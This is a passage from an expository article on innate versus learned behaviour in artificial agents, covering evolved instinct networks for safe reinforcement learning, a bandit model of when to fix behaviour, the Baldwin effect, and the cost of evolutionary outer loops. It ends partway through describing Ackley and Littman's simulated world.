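# Innate and Learned Behaviour in Artificial Agents: Fixed Evolved Networks that Modulate a Learning Network

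## What innate and learned mean in an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Many agents choose actions using a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical weight, and together the weights determine the network's output for each input. Such an agent learns when experience changes its weights. In some designs, a learning network adjusts its weights throughout the agent's life, while another part of the agent keeps its initial settings and influences the learning network. If that fixed part is a network that modifies the learning network's actions, it is called an instinct network. Its settings come from an earlier, slower process, usually simulated evolution.

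In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) built an agent with an evolved instinct network modelled on animal instinct. They motivated the design with two examples from nature: infants who react to spiders and snakes, and rats that avoid the smell of carnivores. Both examples are more complicated than the comparison suggests, and the complications affect what "innate" can mean in a machine.

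### Instinct in animals

The rat evidence is the stronger of the two. Ferrero, Lemon and colleagues (2011), in *Detection and avoidance of a carnivore odor by prey*, isolated a chemical, 2-phenylethylamine, from bobcat urine and measured its concentration in the urine of 38 mammal species. The concentration exceeded 2 micromolar in 18 of the 19 carnivores and in none of the other 19 species. The researchers then put rats in a square arena with a sample in one corner and tracked them for ten minutes. When the sample was water, the rats spent 26.7% of the time in its quadrant, close to the 25% expected by chance. They spent only 5.2% of the time there when it was lion urine and 8.0% when it was the pure compound. They did not avoid a close chemical relative of the compound. Rats that smelled 2-phenylethylamine also had nearly twice as much corticosterone, a stress hormone, in their blood as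 rats that smelled water. When the team used an enzyme to destroy the compound in diluted lion urine, the rats no longer significantly avoided the urine. They avoided it again when the team put the compound back.

That laboratory result is a very clear demonstration of what triggers an instinct. But wild Norway rats collecting food in a familiar habitat did not avoid predator scents, according to the field study *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food*.

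The evidence from infants is weaker, and it concerns arousal rather than fear. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, showed photographs to six-month-olds and measured how far their pupils widened, a sign of arousal. Sixteen infants saw spiders and flowers matched for colour, size and brightness, and their pupils widened by an average of 0.14 mm for the spiders and 0.03 mm for the flowers. The same infants' pupils widened by 0.16 mm for both snakes and fish. The researchers suspected that arousal from the snakes had carried over to the fish, so they showed only snakes to one new group of sixteen and only fish to another. This time, pupils widened by 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish.

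The infants' arousal does not show that they were afraid. Hoehl and colleagues note that toddlers between 18 and 36 months show little fear of live snakes and spiders, and they read their result as evidence that evolution has prepared infants to acquire such fears easily. Denzer (2018), in a commentary on the study, doubts even this, because the spider pictures were more complex than the flower pictures and complexity alone could widen the pupils. Grbic and Risi cite the study for a "congenital fear" of spiders and snakes, which it did not find. If Hoehl and colleagues are right, infants are born with a readiness to learn fearful behaviour and must still learn the behaviour itself.

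Grbic and Risi also define instincts as innate behaviours that learning within a lifetime does not modify. Real instincts often don't fit that definition. A dark disc that expands overhead, like a diving bird, makes an untrained mouse freeze or run for shelter. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) showed mice this disc repeatedly over six days without harming them. The mice stopped reacting significantly, and their reactions were still low three weeks later. After a single day of training in which the disc came with an electric shock to the feet, the mice froze at it again. The same procedure with a dimming disc, which mice do not innately fear, produced no fear, so the original instinct had evidently left something behind that made the fear easy to relearn. Brain recordings showed that activity in the two midbrain areas that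 drive the innate reaction faded during the harmless exposures and did not recover when the freezing did. The relearned fear depended on cells in the hippocampus, a region associated with memory.

It is still unclear how general such changes are. In Conway and colleagues' mice, the loss of fear carried over to an unfamiliar arena, but *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior* reports that a change of surroundings brings back much of the freezing. *Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) found that mice need certain areas of the visual cortex while they learn to suppress their escapes from a visual threat, but not afterwards. Crayfish, which naturally move towards blue light, can learn to avoid it, whereas *Hard limits to cognitive flexibility* reports that ants can learn to ignore a pheromone trail but not to avoid one. A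 network frozen for an agent's whole life is therefore stricter than most animal instincts, and engineers choose this idealisation of the biology for its possible benefits.

### Trial, error and noise

The learning network in these agents usually learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by a numerical score. The agent has a policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. After each action the environment returns a new situation and a reward, a number that expresses how good the outcome was, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a run of actions goes up. In the common family of methods known as policy gradients, the algorithm estimates the direction in which to shift the weights as

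∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log f_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · R(sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected total reward, f_θ(aₜ | sₜ) for the policy's probability of taking action a in state s at time t, and R for the estimated reward to come. The update makes each action more probable in proportion to the estimated reward that follows it.

The formula works only if the agent varies its actions, because an agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would never find out whether something else was better. For movements on a continuous scale, the standard way to add this variation is with noise. The network outputs a mean action μ, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution around μ with spread σ.

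Noise does not depend on where the agent is standing. Grbic and Risi give the example of a robot that looks for a goal in a maze with crevasses. Suppose its policy is to walk straight ahead, 10 cm from an edge, and the noise displaces each step sideways with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The policy would be safe without noise, but each step that starts on that line now has about a 1 in 44 chance of carrying the robot over the edge, and learning commonly takes thousands of steps.

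A hazard is a state that the agent should never enter, even while it explores, and each time step that it spends in one is a violation. The designer can attach a penalty to hazards, but the agent receives it only on entering one, so an agent that starts out ignorant has to commit violations to learn to avoid them. The penalty must also be the right size, because the agent learns unsafe behaviour if it is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. In a simulation, a violation wastes only computing time, but a factory robot that works beside people cannot learn this way. This is the practical reason for giving an agent some caution in advance.

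### Two loops, and what passes between them

Evolution and learning are both ways of adapting to an environment. According to Nolfi and Floreano's *Learning and Evolution*, evolution can follow changes that take many generations, while learning deals with changes too quick or unpredictable for that. Evolution's feedback is a single number per life, the fitness, which measures how well the individual did overall. A learner receives continuous sensory information, but most of it indicates only very indirectly what the learner should do differently.

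Programmers reproduce this arrangement as two nested loops. The outer loop slowly shapes what an agent starts life with, and the inner loop is learning within one life, on one task. In an experiment that Nolfi and Floreano describe, the outer loop began with 100 neural networks, each controlling a simulated creature in a grid world with scattered food. During its life, each creature learned to predict what its sensors would register after its next move. At the end of life, the program ranked the creatures by how much they had eaten, made five copies of each of the best 20, and altered five randomly chosen weights in every copy. Selection was therefore based on eating rather than on the prediction that the creatures learned.

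In meta-learning, or learning to learn, the outer loop can use gradients instead of evolution to search for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Grbic and Risi had the same aim but used evolution. Their outer loop set the learning network's starting weights, its learning rate and the amount of noise in its actions, along with all the weights of the instinct network. Their inner loop changed only the learning network.

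The designer of an artificial agent decides what happens to its learned weights when its life ends. In the grid-world experiment, the program discarded them, and the offspring inherited the weights that the parent was born with. This is called Darwinian evolution. In Lamarckian evolution, the offspring inherit what the parent learned. The first name is slightly inaccurate, because Darwin believed that habits sometimes become hereditary. Later in the nineteenth century, August Weismann drew a sharp line between hereditary material and everything that happens to the body. Learned changes cannot easily cross that line in animals, but a program can pass on learned weights with one copying instruction.

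The experiments that Nolfi and Floreano review suggest that the value of inheriting learned weights depends on how much circumstances vary. Ackley and Littman found Lamarckian evolution, which passes learned weights to offspring, far more effective in an environment that stays the same. Sasaki and Tokoro found that Darwinian evolution, which discards them, does much better when the environment changes or when individuals have different experiences. The likely reason is that weights tuned to one individual's circumstances work poorly in different ones. Grbic and Risi's agents had to reach a different goal in each task, so the program reset the learning network to its inherited weights after every task. Learned traits can also become inborn without copying, through the Baldwin effect, in which selection favours individuals who have less left to learn.

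### Three senses of "innate"

Scientists have never agreed on a definition of "innate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports that the biologist Patrick Bateson counted six meanings, including present at birth, adapted over the course of evolution, and unchanging throughout development. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected 26 candidate definitions and rejected all but eight. Bateson complained that researchers switch between meanings. For example, they show that a trait is present at birth and infer, without further evidence, that the environment cannot alter it. His work on imprinting in young birds had shown that traits which appear early can depend heavily on particular experiences.

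Northcott and Piccinini's *Conceived This Way* defends the word "innate", which some philosophers would drop, and treats innateness as a matter of degree. On their account, a trait is innate to the extent that it is caused by factors inside the organism at the organism's origin, and acquired to the extent that it is caused by outside factors.

Three of the senses matter most for an artificial agent, and an engineer can check each of them separately. To see whether a component is present before experience, the engineer can inspect the agent before its first time step. Whether the component is a product of the outer loop can be checked from its history. To see whether it stays unchanged during life, the engineer can compare the weights at the beginning and the end. A component can easily have one of these properties without the others. Random starting weights are present before experience,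 but no outer loop shaped them. A handwritten safety rule is present from the start and never changes, but no outer loop produced it. The table applies the three senses to four harder cases.

| Component | Present before experience | Product of the outer loop | Unchanged during life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved starting weights that then learn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen pre-trained network | Yes, if life begins after pre-training | Yes, if pre-training counts as the outer loop | Yes |
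| Evolved learning rule | Yes | Yes | The rule, yes; the weights it sets, no |
| Evolved recurrent network with fixed weights | Yes | Yes | The weights, yes; the behaviour, no |

Evolved starting weights illustrate Bateson's warning, because they are inborn by any ordinary standard, yet the inner loop can overwrite all of them. If the outer loop has put some caution into the starting weights, that caution may be lost within the first hundred learning steps. An instinct network differs from evolved starting weights in that its weights stay fixed while the agent learns.

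Whether a frozen pre-trained network counts as innate or learned depends on when the agent's life is taken to begin. The network's weights were learned from data, but the agent that now carries it received them already set. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, the Obelisk Team (2025), a group at the Astera Institute in California, sort behaviour by four sources: innate, from evolution; learned, from experience during life; instructed, by imitation or command; and planned, by imagining courses of action and comparing their results. They observe that most of machine learning trains innate responses, because they treat training as the counterpart of evolution. This usage is defensible as long as one states when life begins. Northcott and Piccinini's definition, applied to a machine, also depends on that starting point, since the weights are intrinsic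 to the agent if it originates on the day of deployment and acquired if it originates on the first day of training.

Evolved learning rules show that "innate" describes components of an agent rather than the whole agent. A Hebbian rule, for instance, adjusts a connection according to the joint activity of the two units it joins. Evolution can permanently set the details of such a rule, while the weights the rule produces depend on the agent's experience. The rule is then innate in all three senses, but the resulting behaviour is not innate in any of them. Hoehl and colleagues similarly propose that infants have an inborn disposition that needs experience to become a fear.

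Recurrent networks are the hardest case for the idea of a fixed network, because their units feed activity back into the network and so earlier inputs affect later outputs. Yamauchi and Beer evolved networks of this kind in 1995. Nolfi and Floreano report that the networks' behaviour looked like reinforcement learning, although their weights never changed and all the adaptation took place in the activations. They reserve "learning" for lasting changes in weights and call adaptation through activations "memory", but they grant that the two can produce similar behaviour.

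The Obelisk Team recently measured how far the effect can go. Their agent, a recurrent network with frozen weights, made three simulated attempts at a task and then one that counted. The best plan was to open a door and release "angels", characters that kill the zombies chasing the agent. The team varied the reward the agent received during the simulated attempts whenever an angel killed a zombie. The agent opened the door in the final attempt 86% of the time with the normal reward of 2, 61% with a reward of 0, and 25% with a punishment of 4. The weights were identical in all three conditions, so frozen weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. An instinct network responds to the same observation in the same way throughout its life only if it also keeps no memory from one moment to the next.

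### How a fixed part can act on a learner

A fixed part of the agent can supply the reward by scoring how good the agent's situation is, and the learning network then learns to increase that score. This fixed scoring function is called an innate evaluation. A fixed part can also gate the learning network by multiplying its activations by values the fixed part computes, which silences some units in some situations. Or it can correct the learning network's actions by weakening or replacing a proposed movement before the agent carries it out.

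## When a behaviour should be fixed, and what fixing it saves

A designer has to decide which behaviours belong in the fixed part before deciding how that part should act on a learning network. Biologists' standard answer is that evolution should fix what works for every member of a species and leave to learning what differs from one individual to the next. Running from a predator is rarely a mistake, so an animal can be born with the reflex. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the contrasting example of an animal that eats fruit, which might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are.

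This answer leaves out time. An individual spends part of its life learning and can use what it learns only in the part that remains. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) asked how the best mix of fixed and learned behaviour depends on how much the environment varies between individuals, how long the right behaviour takes to learn, and how long the individual lives. They started with a problem small enough to solve on paper.

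### A choice between two arms

The problem is a two-armed bandit, a standard exercise that takes its name from slot machines. An agent has two levers, or arms, and its life consists of T pulls. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm pays a random amount whose average, μ, stays the same throughout the agent's life but differs between agents:

μ ~ N(−1, σp²)

Each agent's μ comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. Each pull then gives a reward of μ plus noise with standard deviation σl.

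The risky arm is worse than the safe arm on average, but it is better for some agents. If σp is small, nearly every agent does best with the safe arm. If σp is very large, the two arms are about equally likely to be better. The noise σl determines how hard the problem is to learn, because an agent needs more pulls to estimate the average reward of a noisier arm.

Lange and Sprekeler considered agents that pull the risky arm n times at the start of life, estimate its average, and then stay with whichever arm looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is

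n* = argmaxₙ { −n + E[ (T − n) · μ · p(μ̂ > 0) ] }

where "argmax" means the value of n that makes the expression in braces largest. The term −n is the price of exploring, since each pull of the risky arm pays −1 on average. After exploring, the agent has T − n pulls left. The symbol μ̂ stands for its estimate of μ, and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that the estimate comes out positive. In that case the agent stays with the risky arm and earns μ per pull on average. Otherwise it moves to the safe arm and earns nothing more, so the formula needs no term for that outcome. The E takes the average over all the values of μ that an agent might face and over the noise.

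The estimate itself is a weighted average of −1, which is what the agent should expect before it has pulled anything, and r̄, the mean of the n payouts it has seen:

μ̂ = (−1/σp² + n·r̄/σl²) / (1/σp² + n/σl²)

The noisier the arm, the less weight the payouts get.

Without noise the calculation is short. One pull reveals μ exactly, so the only question is whether to make that pull. An agent that never explores earns 0. An agent that explores once loses 1 on average, and on each of the remaining T − 1 pulls it collects μ if μ is positive and 0 if it isn't. The average of that last quantity is

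g(σp) = σp · φ(1/σp) − Φ(−1/σp)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. Exploring pays if (T − 1) · g(σp) is greater than 1.

For σp = 1, g is 0.24197 − 0.15866, or about 0.0833. T − 1 must then exceed 12.003, so exploring is worthwhile from T = 14 onwards, and a life of 13 pulls is just too short. For σp = 0.5, g is 0.026995 − 0.022750, or about 0.00425. T − 1 must then exceed 235.6, so exploring is worthwhile only from T = 237. Halving the variation between agents' worlds makes the shortest life in which exploring is worthwhile about seventeen times as long, even though the agent still learns everything there is to know from a single pull.

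Noise further lengthens the shortest life in which exploring is worthwhile. After n noisy pulls, different agents' estimates are spread around −1 with standard deviation s = σp·√(n / (n + σl²/σp²)), which is smaller than σp. The gain per remaining pull is then g(s) rather than g(σp), and exploring is worthwhile if (T − n) · g(s) is greater than n. The table gives the shortest life T for which some n meets this condition.

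| Variation between worlds, σp | Noise, σl | Exploratory pulls | Shortest life in which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 237 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 368 |

Among agents with σp = 1 and σl = 3 that live for 100 pulls, the risky arm is better for 16%. It gives those agents an average reward of 0.53 per pull, so one that knew this from birth could collect about 53 over its life. But finding out takes so many pulls that any planned period of exploration would lose more reward than it gained, on average. So every agent does best to take the safe arm from birth, including the 16% for whom the risky arm is better. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that the behaviours worth fixing include those that always work and those too complex to learn within a reasonable part of a life.

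For simplicity, the model assumes that agents choose n in advance. An agent that could give up early after a run of bad payouts would lose less by exploring, so in the two noisy cases it would start to explore in shorter lives than the table shows. The model also assumes that the worst result of a pull is a low payout. If trying the risky arm carried a repair bill of 99 on top of its average loss of 1, the shortest life in which exploring is worthwhile would rise from 14 pulls to 1,202 in the noiseless case with σp = 1. The case for fixing a behaviour grows in proportion to the damage that exploration can do to the agent or the people around it.

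### What meta-training arrives at

Using the formula requires knowing σp, σl and T, but an outer loop usually has only the scores of the agents it tries. To test whether an outer loop would find the same answer, Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on the bandit across a grid of values for σp and σl. At each step, a network received its previous action, the resulting reward, and a clock signal. The outer loop adjusted the weights by gradient descent, and within a life the networks could adapt only through their activations.

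The researchers then tested the networks on bandits in which the risky arm always had an average payoff of −1. Every pull of that arm was a mistake, so they used the number of pulls to measure how much exploration the outer loop had built in. As the formula predicted, the networks explored and then settled on an arm in one range of conditions, and in the other they took the safe arm every time, even when the risky arm was better. The boundary between the two ranges also moved in the predicted direction as lifetimes grew.

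Close to the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights, under conditions where learning was the better strategy, but only slightly. Some networks never tried the risky arm, while the others explored to widely varying degrees. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

The formula shows where the split comes from. With σp = 1, σl = 3 and a life of 400 pulls, an agent that makes ten exploratory pulls gains about 0.9 on average over its life. An agent that makes only one loses almost 1, because it gives up reward on that pull and learns almost nothing from it. A little exploration is therefore worse than none, and an outer loop that improves its networks in small steps can get stuck at no exploration. If a designer trains one agent and it doesn't learn, that doesn't show that learning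 was useless in that environment, since another run with the same settings might have produced an agent that learns.

The pattern also appeared in a less artificial task. The agents moved around a 6-by-6 grid with three invisible goals, and each visit to a goal earned a reward and sent the agent back to its starting corner. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11, and both changed location between lives. Agents trained for short lives, such as 10 steps, walked straight to the small reward again and again. Agents trained for longer lives first searched for the medium reward, and those trained for lives of around 50 steps searched for the largest. Agents trained for one lifespan did worse when given a longer or shorter one.

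Lange and Sprekeler warn that this can cause a problem in robotics. Engineers who train a controller in simulation and then move it to a real robot want it to adapt within a few steps, because long trial and error can damage the machine. But training for quick adaptation also pushes the outer loop towards fixed habits, so the robot explores too little to find the best behaviour.

### How learning can guide evolution

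In the bandit, the fixed behaviour is so simple that any outer loop will find it. Many useful behaviours, however, work only if a large number of parts are right at once, and an outer loop that relies on random variation may never find the combination. Learning can help it find the combination through the Baldwin effect, which James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan both proposed in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan published what they believed to be the first computer simulation of the effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

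Their organisms have a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can take three forms: 1 makes the connection present, 0 makes it absent, and ? installs a switch that the organism can open or close during its life. Of the 1,048,576 possible networks, only the one with all 20 connections is useful, so an organism with 19 correct connections is no better off than one with none. Learning is crude. On every trial the organism sets all its switches at random, and if it hits on the good network, it keeps those settings for life.

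The population has 1,000 organisms, and each gets 1,000 trials. In the first generation, half of the genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. After each generation, the program selects parents, favouring organisms that found the good network early, and mixes their genes to make the next 1,000. Offspring inherit the genes their parents were born with, so they don't inherit the switch settings their parents learned.

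An organism with even one 0 cannot find the good network, because no switch can make up for a connection that the genes rule out. Only about 3 of the first 1,000 organisms have no 0. Such an organism has 13 switches on average, which gives it roughly an 11% chance of finding the good network in 1,000 trials. With 10 switches the chance is 62%. With 5 it is close to certain, and the search takes only 32 trials on average. Organisms with more correct genes succeed more often and earlier, so selection can favour them long before any organism has all 20. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

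They also claim that one learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism. The numbers support this. The first generation makes a million guesses in total, and each random guess has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of hitting the target. Without learning, evolution would have to produce about a million organisms to make as many guesses.

The same program without learning never solved the problem. Even if an organism with all the right genes had appeared, mating with an ordinary partner would have broken up the combination. Hinton and Nowlan estimated that such an organism would leave fewer than one equally good child on average, so the combination would die out. With learning, the average rises above one, because a child that inherits some 1s and some switches can still complete the network by learning.

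The 0s disappear by about the twentieth generation, and the genes settle at about 55% 1s and 45% switches, according to the summary in Houghton (2024), *Cooperation as well as learning*. *How to Shift Bias* reports an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, on a scale where an organism that never finds the good network scores 1. By then the program had produced 50,000 organisms, less than a twentieth of the number of possible networks.

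Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that their example is extreme. If partly correct solutions bring some benefit, evolution can improve them step by step with little help from learning. They add that the Baldwin effect can begin only if the organisms can already recognise the good network when they find it. An artificial agent likewise needs some built-in measure of success before its learning can guide an outer loop.

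### Whether learned behaviour becomes innate

People often describe the Baldwin effect as turning habits into instincts. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) separates it into two transitions, one in which the ability to learn proves valuable and spreads, and another in which genes come to produce what individuals used to learn. The paper's subtitle calls the speeding up of evolution an illusion.

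Hinton and Nowlan's simulation is good evidence for the spread of learning, but it shows only part of the change to instinct. Once the genes settle, a typical organism is born with 11 of its 20 connections correct and has to learn the other 9. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little pressure to fix the last few connections, because an organism can learn them in a few trials. This can't account for all nine, which take 512 random trials on average. Chance may have eliminated the correct form (1) of some genes early on, so that selection could no longer favour it. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), which re-examined the model, found that if the frequency of 1s is above roughly 40%, a population of this size has a fair chance of producing an organism with all 20. Its genes then quickly take over the whole population, despite the disruption from mating. The same model can apparently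 end in complete instinct or in a lasting mixture of instinct and learning.

Le (2026), in *Relocating Nonlinearity*, measured the change to instinct directly by recording how well the best individual in every generation performed before and after learning. The individuals are small computer programs rather than agents, evolved by genetic programming and made of operations such as addition and multiplication. Each program turns an input into a single number, and a standard statistical learner then learns to predict the right answer from that number. A program's fitness depends on the learner's prediction. The learner starts afresh with every program, so nothing it learns passes to the next generation.

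Le distinguishes two possible outcomes. In assimilation, the program gets better at giving the right answer unaided, until the learner has nothing left to add. In what Le calls evolving learnability, performance after learning improves while the program's own performance stays flat or declines. Le tried 63 combinations of problem and method, with thirty runs of each. Assimilation occurred in 4, and the gap between innate and learned performance widened in 44. Three of the four cases of assimilation came from ordinary genetic programming, which has no separate learner, so any success is innate by definition. Only one of the 54 combinations with a learner showed assimilation.

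Evolution moved away from programs that could answer correctly without the learner, as one of the problems illustrates. The input is a row of eight values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first four. The learner was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. In the first generation, the best programs were right 71.3% of the time, with or without the learner. By the last generation, they were right every time with the learner but only 39.4% of the time without it, worse than random guessing.

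An incomplete program can be an ideal starting point for a learner. Suppose a program adds up the four relevant inputs. The sum is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the right answers are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1 respectively. The sum is a poor answer, but a random forest only has to memorise five cases to get from it to the right one. The program is also easier to evolve than one that multiplies the four inputs.

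Le draws on Giles Mayley's argument about when assimilation should occur. Two individuals that end up equally good after learning leave equally many offspring, whatever they were born with, so learning shields differences in their genes from selection. Selection favours the innate version only if having to learn the behaviour reduces fitness enough to outweigh this shielding. In Le's system it doesn't reduce fitness at all, because the program measures fitness after the learner has finished. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an organism that takes longer to learn has fewer offspring, which probably explains why at least half of the behaviour became innate.

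Mayley's argument applies to robots as well as to small programs with a statistical learner attached. If an outer loop scores agents only on how well they behave at the end of their lives, an agent that was cautious from birth has no advantage over one that learned caution through a hundred accidents. A designer who wants the caution to be innate has to include what happens during learning in the score, or put the caution in a part of the agent that cannot learn.

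### How much a genome can hold

Animals seem to have many more innate behaviours than Le's results suggest. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species digs the burrow of its biological parents. In nature, learning takes time, and some young die before they finish. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If both reach the same adult level, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. The second can outcompete the first only if learning eventually takes it to a higher level.

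Whatever is innate also has to fit into the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold no more than about one gigabyte of information. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections in all. Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a connection goes to takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold at two bits per letter, which roughly matches Zador's estimate of six orders of magnitude. A genome can list every connection in a worm with 302 neurons and 7,000 connections, but in a mammal it can encode only rules for growing the brain.

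Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is useful. A short set of rules can't record the details of every situation that an animal's ancestors met, so the rules it does contain are likely to be general. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have quite similar wiring. Genome size also does not appear to be a hard limit, because one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours.

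A computer program has no such bottleneck. It can copy every weight of a network into the next generation, so capacity puts no practical limit on how much behaviour a designer can fix. A designer might still impose a bottleneck on purpose, hoping to get instincts that work in unfamiliar situations. Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, restate the biological problem for artificial networks and compress a network between generations. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, report that this method sped up training. They object that it passes learned weights on to the next generation, which makes it Lamarckian and a doubtful model of how animals evolve.

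### Starting weights that speed up learning

An outer loop can also leave a behaviour to be learned and improve the starting weights. In *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, Wang (2020) notes that researchers have connected the best-known method for doing this, model-agnostic meta-learning, with the Baldwin effect. Midler and Pan Vazquez looked for the same benefit from evolution alone, with no inheritance of learned weights.

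In their main experiment, a network had to learn facts about animals and plants, such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Each generation had 100 networks, and each network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The program then picked the three that had learned most successfully and made the next generation by adding small random changes to the weights those three had *before* training. The experiment ran for 4,000 generations.

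Evolution improved the networks' ability to learn the task without improving their innate knowledge of it. Their errors before training stayed flat or even increased over the generations, but they learned about eleven times faster. A network with random starting weights needed 1,597 epochs on average to reach more than 99% accuracy, and a network from the last generation needed 148. Le describes this effect in a quite different system and calls it evolving learnability.

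The networks evolved on the same facts they later had to learn, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would learn other facts faster. Midler and Pan Vazquez also tried their method on a control problem, in which a network pushes a cart from side to side to keep a pole upright. After 2,000 generations, the evolved network kept the pole up for an average of 5 time steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 7 for an untrained network. The evolved network chose the same direction as successful networks more often than chance would predict, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign of hidden learning. They don't report testing whether it could then learn the control problem faster.

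### When the outer loop pays for itself

Whether the outer loop produces a fixed behaviour or better starting weights, its cost comes before any agent benefits. Let C_outer be that cost, C_scratch the cost of learning one task from random weights, and C_adapt the cost of learning it with the help of what the outer loop produced. Over N lives, learning from scratch costs N · C_scratch, and the alternative costs C_outer + N · C_adapt. The two are equal when

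N = C_outer / (C_scratch − C_adapt)

Beyond that number of lives, the outer loop has repaid its cost. If C_adapt is no smaller than C_scratch, it never will.

Midler and Pan Vazquez's figures show that it can take many lives to recover the training used by the outer loop. If the population stayed at 100 throughout, their outer loop used 100 × 100 × 4,000 = 40 million epochs. Each later life saves 1,597 − 148 = 1,449 epochs, so it would take 27,606 lives to make up the total. Grbic and Risi's outer loop also uses computation that later lives have to make up.

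All three costs have to be in the same unit. This often favours the outer loop, which can run in simulation while the agents that benefit from it may be physical robots. If a training step on a robot costs a thousand times as much as a simulated one, the break-even point in the example drops from 27,606 lives to 28.

The formula also applies only if each agent would otherwise have to learn from scratch. If all the agents face exactly the same task, training one and copying its weights to the rest takes much less training overall. In Midler and Pan Vazquez's experiment, that would have taken 1,597 epochs in total. An outer loop is worth running only if the tasks differ enough that a copied solution fails, yet have enough in common that something learned across many of them still helps. The tasks must also stay within that range until the training saved over many lives equals the training the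 outer loop required. Lange and Sprekeler's grid-world agents did worse as soon as their lifetime changed, which suggests that even a modest change in conditions can reduce the saving.

The formula also omits the quality of the final behaviour. It compares the resources needed to reach the same performance, but an agent with a fixed behaviour may never perform as well as a free learner would. For example, the agents that always take the safe arm don't need to learn, but in some of their worlds they miss out on a large reward throughout their lives. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to run a separate instinct network at every time step, which continues long after learning is over.

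For safety, the most important omission is the cost of accidents. Let V_scratch and V_adapt be the average number of violations during one life with and without learning from scratch, and let h be the harm done by one violation, expressed in the same unit as the training costs. The break-even point becomes

N = C_outer / [ (C_scratch − C_adapt) + h · (V_scratch − V_adapt) ]

If the harm from one violation is equivalent to running 10,000 epochs, and the outer loop's product prevents one violation per life, the figure of 27,606 lives falls to 3,494. If a violation is harmful enough, preventing it in a single life justifies running the whole outer loop. This holds only if accidents during the outer loop are harmless. Midler and Pan Vazquez's procedure ran through 400,000 training lives, and an outer loop of that size on real robots would cause far more accidents than it could later prevent.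 The outer loop therefore has to run in simulation, and how many real accidents it prevents depends on whether the simulated hazards resemble the real ones.

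## A fixed evaluation that supplies the learner's reward

In most reinforcement learning, the designer writes the rule that scores the learner's actions. Animals have no designer, and *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that part of their scoring has to be innate. When an animal learns, some evaluation must determine which changes in its behaviour count as improvements. The animal may have learned that evaluation too, but only with the guidance of another, and the chain must end in one that the animal did not learn. Nothing in physics makes injury painful, for instance, but it usually is, because animals that enjoyed being injured would have left fewer descendants. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the term "steering subsystem" for the parts of the brain that he thinks supply such innate evaluations.

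Hinton and Nowlan's simulation took such an evaluation for granted, but it can also evolve along with the behaviour it guides.

### Ackley and Littman's artificial world

Ackley and Littman (1992) asked in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* whether learning could work if natural selection were the only feedback. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in, walls, and carnivores that hunt them. Nobody scores the agents. According to the lecture notes *GAs in Scientific Models*, an agent with enough stored energy either clones itself, with mutations, or mates with a neighbour.

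The original paper left many settings unstated. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and published all their settings. Their grid measures 100 by 100 cells. A move uses 0.3 units of energy out of a maximum of 100, eating a plant restores energy to the maximum, and a carnivore's attack removes a tenth of full health. An agent dies when its energy or health reaches zero. Agents see four cells in each direction and carnivores see six, but carnivores cannot see an agent in a tree.

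Each agent has two small networks that receive the same 28 inputs. Twenty-four of these encode how close the nearest plant, carnivore or other kind of cell is in each of the four directions. The rest are the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant.

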